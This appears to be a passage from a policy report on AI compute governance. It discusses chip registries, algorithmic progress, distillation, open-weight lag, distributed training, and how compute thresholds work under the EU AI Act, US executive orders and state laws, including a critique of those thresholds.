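Sastry and colleagues use "visibility" for the ability to know who is developing and using advanced AI, and how. One of their proposals is an international registry of AI chips, to which chipmakers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer. Auditors could then work out where a missing chip had left the legal trade. The registry depends on the concentrated supply chain, because someone with a secret factory could make unregistered "ghost chips", though a factory anywhere near the state of the art would be extremely hard to build.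 When they wrote, it was still an open question how to attach an identifier to each chip cheaply and without damaging it.

Allocation means steering AI by changing who gets compute, and when. Subsidized computing for universities is a mild form. A much stronger form is a "compute reserve", in which one or more governments would buy most or all of the leading chips at market price and release them at a pace they chose. If the reserve decided that AI was advancing somewhat too fast, it might fill half of each order from the past six months and hold back the other half for at least six more. It could rent out the stored chips for less risky work. Excludability makes such a reserve possible, but it would be expensive. It would probably push up the price of chips, and its stock would lose value as better ones appeared. It would also let a few officials control how fast the entire field advanced.

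Enforcement is the ability to prevent or respond to rule violations. The most dramatic proposal is a shared start switch for risky training runs. The chips would begin a large job only after several parties, perhaps including a regulator and an independent auditor, had approved it with cryptographic signatures. Some nuclear weapons have similar locks that require more than one authorized person to open. The switch would stop a reckless developer from acting alone, but any party with a signature could also block useful work. The parties would also need details to judge a run that the developer may consider trade secrets.

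Sastry and colleagues write that they "vary significantly in their views of which of these, if any, would be desirable", and that small design details could decide whether a policy does more good than harm. Five of the nineteen co-authors, including the lead author, listed OpenAI as an affiliation, and Heim and colleagues say it is healthy to suspect the paper of bias toward AI developers. The paper is therefore better evidence that its co-authors thought these policies worth studying than that they wanted governments to adopt them.

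### The comparison with uranium

Compute is the part of AI that inspectors can count, which makes it an exception to an argument Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison made in 2023. They said AI would be harder to control than nuclear weapons, because weapons are physical objects that inspectors can count and AI is digital. An appendix to the paper by Sastry and colleagues compares compute to uranium.

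Mines and mills turn uranium ore into a concentrate called yellowcake, and enrichment plants turn that into fuel for power stations or, with further enrichment, for bombs. Similarly, factories turn raw materials into chips, and data centers use the chips to train models that may be harmless or dangerous. Both processes are slow and expensive, and both have stages that outsiders can monitor. Nuclear inspectors rely heavily on accounting, backed by serial numbers, remote monitoring and site visits. They focus on enrichment because it determines a country's "breakout time", the minimum time the country would need to produce enough material for one bomb. The training times given above for clusters of different sizes are a rough equivalent for AI.

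Chips look easier to control than nuclear technology in one respect, because only one company makes the EUV machines used to produce the most advanced chips. Countries that export nuclear technology coordinate their rules through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and each of the dual-use goods on its list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

The comparison with uranium is weaker in other ways. As Sastry and colleagues point out, a chip is more like the centrifuge that enriches uranium than like the uranium itself, because it processes data as a centrifuge processes uranium. Unlike a centrifuge, it has many ordinary uses. A company with 10,000 AI chips may be training a frontier model or choosing advertisements, so possession alone is weak evidence of intent. Detectors at a border can also pick up radiation from uranium, but not from chips.

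Data centers are also much more widely owned than uranium enrichment plants. Few countries enrich uranium, while Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 10,000 to 30,000 data centers worldwide have enough power to run 100 H100s. Most of these hold no AI chips, but an inspector couldn't tell that from their electricity bills.

Chips also go out of date, while weapons-grade uranium does not on any timescale that matters to inspectors. This forces regulators to keep revising their lists of controlled products, but also makes a hidden stockpile less useful over time. If the record for computing power at a single site keeps doubling every seven months, the pace Epoch AI measured, a secret cluster that matched the largest known site would have only about 30% of the record a year later.

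The most serious difference between a trained model and enriched uranium is that the model can be copied. People who knew how a bomb works have often been unable to build one because they lacked the material. Someone who obtains a trained model has the finished product and can skip the stage that required all the chips. Sastry and colleagues conclude that developers need strong security, and that controls have to be in place before dangerous models become widely available. By contrast, governments built up nuclear controls over decades, largely in response to crises.

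## Whether limits on compute still limit capability

Limiting compute prevents a dangerous capability only if that capability takes a great deal of compute to produce. A given capability takes less compute each year, because researchers find more efficient ways to train, smaller developers copy what larger ones have built, and users can get more out of a finished model by running it for longer. Some developers have also begun to spread training over many sites, which makes a large run harder to spot.

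### Better algorithms

"Algorithmic progress" means anything that reduces the training compute needed for a given level of performance. It usually includes better training data, because most ways of measuring progress can't separate better data from better algorithms.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated the rate from 231 models published between 2012 and 2023. Each had a score for how well it predicted the next token in standard collections of text. They started from a scaling law that relates a model's prediction error, or loss (L), to its number of parameters (N) and training tokens (D):

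**L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ**

The other letters are constants, and E is the error that scaling cannot remove. Ho and colleagues then assumed that a year of progress has the same effect as multiplying N and D by fixed factors, and fitted those factors to the 231 models. They found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, or fell 2.7-fold per year. The 95% confidence interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, which corresponds to a yearly fall of between 1.8-fold and 6.3-fold.

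If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, a capability that needs C FLOP today will need C/rᵗ after t years, and a tenfold fall takes log 10 / log r years. If r is 3, a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today will need 10²⁵ after about 2.1 years and 10²⁴ after 4.2. Training time on a cluster of 1,000 H100s at 40% utilization would drop from eight years to under ten months, and then to about a month.

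Newer estimates are mostly higher, but no more certain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale and compares the models' capability with their training compute. Its central estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold per year, with a range from 1 (no progress) to 50. The range is wide mainly because the estimate of how much capability extra compute adds comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models, which gave rather different results.

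In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, Anson Ho guesses that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. He tries to include the training that follows pretraining, which other estimates don't fully capture, and warns that his guess could change from day to day. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates progress among developers catching up to existing capabilities, by tracking the least compute anyone has used so far to match a given level. Its 60-fold figure depends on subjective weights for the different levels.

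All of these rates assume that progress is equally useful to everyone. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found that large developers benefit much more. They trained small models with and without the main innovations of the past decade. At that scale, a modern transformer (the design behind today's language models) needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM, the older design it replaced. Including published estimates for improvements they couldn't test brought the total reduction in compute to about 76-fold, compared with the 22,000-fold implied by the trend that Ho and colleagues found in 2024.

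Most of the missing progress seems to appear only at larger scales. The transformer's advantage grew as models got bigger, and when Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to typical 2023 training runs, the total gain was 3,360-fold. The transformer itself and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data accounted for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

A hobbyist therefore gets far less from a decade of research than a large company does. Gundlach and colleagues add that limits on compute might slow algorithmic progress itself, because an idea that only helps at large scale is hard to discover without large experiments. But this dependence on scale gives little protection against well-funded followers. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP is hundreds of times larger than the runs to which they extrapolated, so a company that can afford one should get nearly all the benefit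 of the research.

The experiments are also small. Epoch AI points out that the LSTM runs stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, about five orders of magnitude short of the scale that matters. Ho thinks better data explains much of the recent progress, but Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in required compute | Time from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | 3.1 years |
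| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 2.7-fold | 2.3 years |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6-fold | 15 months |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 12 months |
| MIRI (followers only) | 60-fold | 7 months |

These rates mostly describe research done by people. Algorithms could improve faster if AI takes over more of the work, although Epoch AI notes that a shortage of compute for experiments might still hold automated researchers back.

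The price of using AI at a given level of capability can fall without any change in the compute needed to train a model to that level. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of running a model to reach a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. Prices fall partly because hardware gets cheaper, providers charge less, and developers use extra compute in training to make models cheaper to run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate of the algorithmic part alone, which is 3.2-fold a year for open-weight models (those that anyone can download) on a test of graduate-level science questions. That is close to the 2024 figure for training.

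### Copying from stronger models

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. On some benchmarks, it came close to OpenAI's o1, which had been released only months earlier. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts R1's training compute at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, compared with a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, concludes from R1 that export controls alone can't prevent highly capable models from emerging.

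Later Chinese models fit the same pattern. The table shows Epoch AI's estimates of their training compute and their scores on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. For scale, GPT-5.5 scores eight points higher than GPT-5.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 142 |
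| DeepSeek-R1 (updated) | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 142 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 |

DeepSeek's updated R1 matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet three months after Sonnet's release, with about an eighth of the training compute. DeepSeek-V3.2 used a fifth of GPT-4's compute and is far more capable. It also scored within about a point of Grok 4 with less than a hundredth of the compute. However, Epoch AI thinks Grok 4 is probably inefficient for its size, and the compute estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative. Both DeepSeek models fall below the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

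A developer behind the leaders can keep its training compute low through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Its total then leaves out the compute that produced the stronger model. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude.

Distillation needs little data. About 4 billion tokens can be enough to distill R1, while Meta used 15.6 trillion to train Llama 3.1 405B. Distillation works less well as the student model gets smaller. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, the 32-billion-parameter version scored 62% on the science test GPQA Diamond, against R1's 71.5%. The 1.5-billion-parameter version scored 34%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

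Ho's weak guess is that distillation reduces the compute a follower needs severalfold across a broad range of abilities, but not tenfold. The Chinese companies need roughly a tenfold reduction, because Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than MiniMax and Z.ai combined. A leading company can also keep its best model private, so that followers have to distill from a weaker one.

A shortage of compute may push trailing developers to invent methods that use less of it, as Hwang warned in 2018, and DeepSeek has produced several. Ho doubts that this outweighs the advantages of having more chips, since transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google.

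Open-weight models are a good guide to how long a lead lasts, because developers can't control who uses a model once they publish it. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The gap is larger in hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated it at six to seven months in October, based on Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the earlier GLM-5.2 and found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months in its previous evaluations. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

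Developers can prepare for public benchmarks, so these may overstate the capability of open models. *How far behind are open models* reports a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones.

The gap also changes over time. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle in which a leading company makes an advance, such as reasoning, and pulls ahead until others work out how to copy it. In May 2026, Amodei put China six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Moonshot released a model that rivaled Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on key benchmarks. (Those were not necessarily tests of hacking.)

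At MIRI's 60-fold rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would trail by about seven months, which is close to the measured gaps. At the slower rates in the earlier table, it would trail by one to three years. If the slower rates are right, either the followers have more compute than outsiders think or copying accounts for much of their speed.

### Spending compute when the model runs

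A reasoning model works through a problem in writing before it answers, and it often does better if it writes more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as a way to improve capability after training has ended. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute but made inference much more expensive.

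Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that this trend undermines rules based on training compute. If users can get more capability by using more compute at run time, a regulator can't judge what a system can do from its training compute alone.

Llama 3.1 405B illustrates how the compute used to write an answer compares with the compute used in training, although it isn't a reasoning model. At two operations per parameter for each token, writing 10 million tokens about one problem, enough to fill roughly a hundred novels, would take about 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. That is around a five-millionth of the model's training compute, a total that doesn't include compute used to write answers.

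The same numbers support the reply to Ord that total compute matters more when inference matters more. Solving five million problems of that size would take as much compute as the training run, so large-scale use still requires a large data center or cloud account. Ord himself thought that expensive inference would make stolen and openly published models less of a concern, because whoever obtained one would still have to pay to run it.

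This reply works for large-scale use but not for a single dangerous task. The 10-million-token problem would take less than a day of H100 time even at 10% utilization, which costs under $70 at $3 an hour. The model needs several chips to run, but they would finish sooner. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. No plausible limit on compute would prevent someone from spending that much.

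Reinforcement learning makes it harder to distinguish training from inference. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because it put more effort into the later stages of training a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Whether a legal threshold covers these later stages depends on how the law defines training compute.

### Training across many sites

In ordinary training, the chips combine their results after every step, and a step may take only seconds. For a model with 72 billion parameters stored as 16-bit numbers, one full exchange is 144 gigabytes, which takes about 19 minutes to send over a connection of one gigabit per second.

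Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method, from 2023, avoids most of this traffic. Each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps, and the sites then average their changes. Other developers have used related methods to train models over the internet. In 2024, Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens using chips on three continents. By the first formula in this report, that took about 6 × 10²² FLOP. Covenant-72B, from 2026, has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which took roughly 5 × 10²³ FLOP. This is a little more than GPT-3 took in 2020, and about a thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4.

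Large companies also link their own data centers to train a single model, as Google did for Gemini Ultra in 2023. This is less of a problem for governance because each site is large and has a known owner.

Spreading a training run across many sites does not reduce the number of chips it needs. To match Grok 4's training compute in 100 days at 40% utilization, a developer would need about 146,000 H100s. Hiding them in shipping containers, 100 chips to each, would take almost 1,500 containers, and the developer would still have to buy the chips without attracting attention. But a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take only about 30 containers. Distributed training therefore helps an evader most when combined with better algorithms, which let small runs produce more capable models.

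A developer can also split a training run by renting chips from several cloud companies. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that a customer turned away by one provider can divide the work among others, and that software for recognizing AI training becomes less accurate when the work is split this way.

### Who gets a capability first

It may seem that falling requirements favor small developers over large ones. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why they needn't. They define compute efficiency as the performance a developer gets for a given investment in training compute. Cheaper hardware buys more operations per dollar, and better algorithms get more performance from each operation. Improvement in either has two effects:

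- **The access effect.** A given level of performance costs less, so more people can reach it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.
- **The performance effect.** A given investment buys better performance, so those who already spend the most can reach levels that nobody has reached before.

Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual, none of whom increases their spending. At first, none of them can train a model with "Capability X". As efficiency improves, the large investor becomes able to do so first, then the company, and finally the individual, by which time the large investor can train models with capabilities well beyond X.

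Suppose a leader trains with 10²⁶ FLOP and a follower with 10²⁵, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold a year. After 2.1 years, the follower can do what the leader did at the start. If the leader's compute has stayed the same, it still has ten times as much as the follower. If it has grown fivefold a year, in line with the trend for the largest training runs, the leader is now using about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, almost 300 times as much as the follower.

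That advantage shrinks once a model is nearly perfect at a task, because more compute then hardly helps and followers catch up. Leaders can also give up their advantage by publishing a model. But they increasingly keep their algorithms secret, which slows the access effect for everyone else.

Because of the performance effect, a few large developers will usually encounter dangerous capabilities first, so a government that oversees those developers has a chance to learn of a danger early. The danger will still spread because of the access effect. Pilz and colleagues conclude that overseeing large investors can address the most severe risks "at least for a time".

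Compute controls can lengthen the time before weaker models catch up with leading ones, but the value of that time depends on how people use it. Pilz and colleagues want large developers to use it to test their models for dangerous capabilities, share what they find, and help build defenses. In cybersecurity, for example, a leading model could find flaws so that engineers can fix them before attackers have a model good enough to exploit them. Defense may be harder in biology, where even a very capable model might not find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker one.

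The length of the delay depends mostly on who is catching up. Well-funded companies have recently needed about four to ten months to match the leaders. An individual would need far longer to train a comparable model, but may be able to use one that someone else has trained. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched frontier performance within a year. If the leading developer publishes its model or a thief copies it, there is no delay.

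## Compute thresholds in law

If dangerous capabilities tend to appear first in the largest models, a government that wants early warning needs a legal way to identify those models. Lawmakers have mostly used training compute, the number of operations performed in training a model. A developer takes on legal duties when its model's training compute exceeds a threshold, such as 10²⁵ FLOP.

### What a threshold is for

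Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that a compute threshold should serve only as a first filter, separating a few models that deserve a closer look from the many that almost certainly don't. Tests and risk assessments then determine what safety measures a model needs. Other fields of law use similar filters. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, whether or not they have done any harm.

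Heim and Koessler give six reasons for basing thresholds on training compute. It rises with capability and therefore, roughly, with risk. Developers can calculate it easily, and they can do so before training starts, because they have to work out how long a job will take before reserving tens of thousands of chips. A cloud company can check the figure without seeing the model or its data. Compute also rises with cost, so a high threshold leaves out universities and small companies. Finally, it is hard to cheat, because a developer that cuts its training compute without improving its methods gets a weaker model, whereas it could deliberately do badly on a benchmark and keep the capability.

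Compute is an imperfect guide to risk. It predicts a model's loss well, but particular abilities can appear suddenly as loss falls, and performance on a few tasks gets worse. The harm a capable model does also depends on who wants to misuse it and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler therefore call compute a "very crude proxy for risk" and would use it mainly to trigger inexpensive duties, such as notifying the government and testing the model. They would also let it trigger some precautions, such as strong security during training, if the developer could drop them once tests showed they were unnecessary. They think rules on discrimination or copyright shouldn't depend on compute at all.

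### The rules so far

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, required developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including how they protected the models from theft and the results of safety tests. No developer had officially reported a model that large by July 2024, so the order was aimed at the next generation of models. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Heim and Koessler are unsure whether this lower threshold made sense. Specialized biological tools take about a hundredth of the compute of general models, so many more groups can afford to train them, and little research exists on how their abilities grow with compute.

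The order also covered clusters with a peak speed above 10²⁰ FLOP/s. That is about 100,000 H100s, enough to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a month at 40% utilization. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the thresholds now in law come from the EU and from American states.

| Rule | Threshold | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ operations; 10²³ for biological data; 10²⁰ FLOP/s for clusters | Report plans, security measures and test results | Revoked in January 2025 |
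| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| European Commission guidelines | 10²³ FLOP; for modified models, a third of the original's compute | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | Published in July 2025; not binding |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations; extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Safety framework, incident reports within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
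| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in annual revenue | Safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Applies to large frontier developers | Safety framework, annual independent audits from 2028 | Takes effect in January 2027 |

The EU AI Act uses compute less directly than the other laws. Its legal test is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51 presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has them. The provider (the company that puts the model on the market) can try to rebut the presumption, but it carries the burden of proof and must comply in the meantime. It can't rebut the presumption by arguing that its safeguards make a highly capable model safe. The European Commission can also designate a model below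 the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which often means before training begins. Waiting until training ends would be too late for early oversight. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, would have passed 10²⁵ FLOP about 18 days into the 68-day run estimated earlier. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

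The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a lower threshold for lighter duties. The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. It chose this number because it is typical for a model with a billion parameters trained on a lot of data. A weather model or a chess program trained with 10²⁴ FLOP doesn't count as general-purpose because it can't generate these outputs. The test is only indicative, so a model that meets it but can do only a narrow task, such as transcribing speech, doesn't count either. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

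California's first attempt, SB 1047, originally covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Critics objected that the bill would reach ordinary models as compute got cheaper, so the legislature added a second condition, a training cost of at least $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. SB 53, which he signed a year later, uses the developer's revenue instead of the model's training cost.

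The US has no equivalent federal threshold. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the American advocacy group ARI, says the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models "based on unspecified criteria". With a published compute threshold, a developer can at least tell in advance whether a rule applies to it.

### How many models are covered

The most detailed public list of models above the EU threshold ends in mid-2025. By then, Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP and another 22 that it thought were probably below that level but might have reached it. It rated only nine of the 33 compute estimates as high-precision and ten as speculative.

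For many closed language models, Epoch AI infers training compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B took 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, but the method gave 1.5 × 10²⁵, which would wrongly place the model above the EU threshold of 10²⁵. A regulator that relied on outside estimates would make similar mistakes, which is one reason the law requires developers to report their own figures.

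*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how quickly the number of models above compute thresholds will grow. It projects the total compute available for AI, assumes that 30% to 40% of it will go to training released models, and divides that share among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in 2017–2023. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) instead starts from investment in the largest training run and projects how many notable models developers will release each year.

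| Threshold | Models known in spring 2025 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | At least 324 | None given |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | About 30 | 103–306 by the end of 2028 (Kumar and Manning) |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 | 45–148 by the end of 2028 (Kumar and Manning); about 30 by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030 (Epoch AI) |

The two forecasts agree fairly well. If Epoch AI's count grows at a steady rate between 2027 and 2030, it reaches about 120 at the end of 2028, within Kumar and Manning's range. However, Epoch AI's scenarios for 2030 range from 61 to 528, and both forecasts predate GPT-5, which used less training compute than GPT-4.5. If more developers focus on the later stages of training smaller models, fewer models will cross the thresholds than either forecast implies.

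These are counts of models, but a regulator deals with companies, and there are far fewer companies than models. Kumar and Manning also point out that some of the models will never be available in Europe. But companies that modify someone else's model could add to the number under regulation.

### Three models under the EU counting rules

Whether a model crosses 10²⁵ FLOP can depend on which compute its developer counts. The European Commission says providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with some exceptions.

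| Counts toward 10²⁵ FLOP | Does not count |
|---|---|
| Pretraining and fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) | Safety tests and other evaluations |
| Generating private training data, including data the developer throws away | Generating training data that is publicly accessible |
| Training any existing weights that the developer builds into the model | Training a larger model from which the new one is distilled |
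| Other methods of improving the model before release | Experiments that only taught the staff something |

Providers may estimate compute from either the model or the hardware, and the estimate should be accurate to within 30%. A developer that reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith may therefore have used slightly more than 10²⁵.

Suppose a company downloads Llama 3.1 405B, an open model, and trains it further. Under the guidelines, the company becomes the provider of a new model if the further training uses more than a third of the original training compute. The original training used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the threshold is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That much computation would take 1,000 H100s a year and cost roughly $13 million to $27 million at the chip prices used earlier. A company that crossed the threshold would also have to notify the Commission and take on the duties for systemic risk,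 because the original model is above 10²⁵ FLOP.

Very few companies will reach the one-third threshold. Fine-tuning usually takes about 1% as much compute as pretraining, according to Heim and Koessler, and the Commission accepts that few modifications currently qualify. Removing the safeguards from Llama 2 Chat cost $200, so a modification can greatly affect safety while staying far below the threshold.

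If the company can't find out or estimate the original training compute of a model with systemic risk, the threshold becomes a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. For Llama, that would be about a quarter of the usual threshold.

The one-third rule also seems to leave a gap just below the main threshold. A company could take an open model trained with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and add 2.1 × 10²⁴, bringing the total to just over 10²⁵. It would not normally count as the new model's provider, because it added only 26% of the original compute. The Commission could still decide otherwise, since the one-third test is also only indicative.

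Suppose a developer distills Llama 3.1 405B into a new model with 70 billion parameters, training it on 10 trillion tokens that Llama generated. Training the new model takes 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹³, or 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Generating the tokens takes two operations per parameter per token, or 8.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The total of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP is above the threshold. The developer doesn't have to count the 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP that Meta used to train Llama.

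If the developer makes the 10 trillion tokens public, the compute used to generate them no longer counts, and the total drops to 4.2 × 10²⁴. The Commission excludes this compute because public synthetic data may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. But the same model would then be presumed to pose a systemic risk only if the developer kept the tokens private.

Most distillation uses far less data. With 4 billion tokens, which can be roughly enough to distill DeepSeek-R1, both steps together would take about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP. A distilled model will therefore usually stay below 10²⁵ FLOP unless its own pretraining was large. A company that distills its own model may still exceed the threshold, because the Commission takes a broad view of what counts as a single model and treats a provider's later development of it as part of the same life cycle.

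**A model whose main cost is reinforcement learning.** Take a model with 100 billion parameters that its developer pretrains on 10 trillion tokens, for 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. During reinforcement learning, the model writes 20 trillion tokens of attempts, which takes another 4 × 10²⁴. The developer then trains it on the best quarter of them, for 3 × 10²⁴. The total depends on the counting rule:

| What the developer counts | Total | Above 10²⁵ FLOP? |
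|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 6 × 10²⁴ | No |
| All training that changes the parameters | 9 × 10²⁴ | No |
| That training plus all written attempts | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | Yes |

The last line fits the Commission's approach best. In its synthetic data example, a developer that generates 100 samples and keeps 10 must count the compute for all 100, because it needed them all to find the good ones. The same reasoning applies to failed attempts in reinforcement learning. Developers don't have to count the compute used to train a separate reward model, which scores the attempts, but it is less clear whether they must count the compute used to run it.

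Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining, partly because later stages used too little compute to matter. That was reasonable in 2024 but is now out of date. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) cited industry estimates that these stages took 10% to 20% of a model's training compute, and many observers expected the share to rise. California's SB 53 expressly includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in its compute total.

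### Hooker's critique

In a widely discussed critique, *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, concluded that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" (quoted in Ansari). Heim and Koessler replied that she overlooked the limited role of thresholds in actual laws. Some premises of her argument have held up better than others.

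Sara Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Heim and Koessler largely agree, so they want compute to trigger only a closer look at a model. Even for that purpose, a threshold has to catch the right models, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 falls below the EU threshold but scores about as well as Grok 4. The remaining defense of thresholds is that models like Kimi have followed the leaders by some months, so a threshold can still catch the developers that reach a new capability first.

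Hooker also argues that training compute leaves out other sources of capability, such as distillation and longer reasoning at run time. Heim and Koessler acknowledged that improvements after pretraining could match the gains from 5 to 20 times more training compute. They suggested setting thresholds about ten times lower as a buffer, but doubted that such improvements would let a model skip several generations.

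OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that a much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and math, although its training compute was almost certainly below 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI thinks it was probably below 10²⁵. Caputo (2025) warns of serious consequences for rules that assume progress comes from ever larger pretraining runs. Under that assumption, regulators could use the size of a run to predict roughly what the next model could do. Hooker was right to question that assumption. The EU's broad counting rules only partly address the problem, because they include reinforcement learning but not the compute used when people run a finished model.

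In principle, Article 51 of the *AI Act* addresses the objection to hard-coded numbers by requiring the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. In practice, this has been slow. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany pushed for a higher number to ease the burden on their own companies, and that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision. The Commission made a review one of its priorities for 2026, but in April it still hadn't committed to a change, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*.

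Updating a compute threshold is difficult partly because it could reasonably move in either direction. One reason to lower it is that better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less compute. There are also reasons to raise it, since cheaper compute brings more and smaller companies into scope, and experience may show that models just above the threshold are harmless. A study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) proposes regular reviews with advice from experts. Scheduled reviews would keep the decision from being put off, but whoever sets the threshold would still have to weigh these reasons against each other.

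Hooker also complains that nobody has justified the particular numbers. Ball and Ramakrishnan agree that no research shows models above 10²⁶ FLOP to be especially likely to cause a catastrophe. Supporters of SB 1047 mostly defended the number as a rough way to capture the generation after GPT-4. That is a weak basis for heavy penalties or a ban, but it is adequate for requiring companies to notify a regulator and run tests, because complying costs a large company relatively little even if the threshold is wrong.

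### Other ways to decide who is covered

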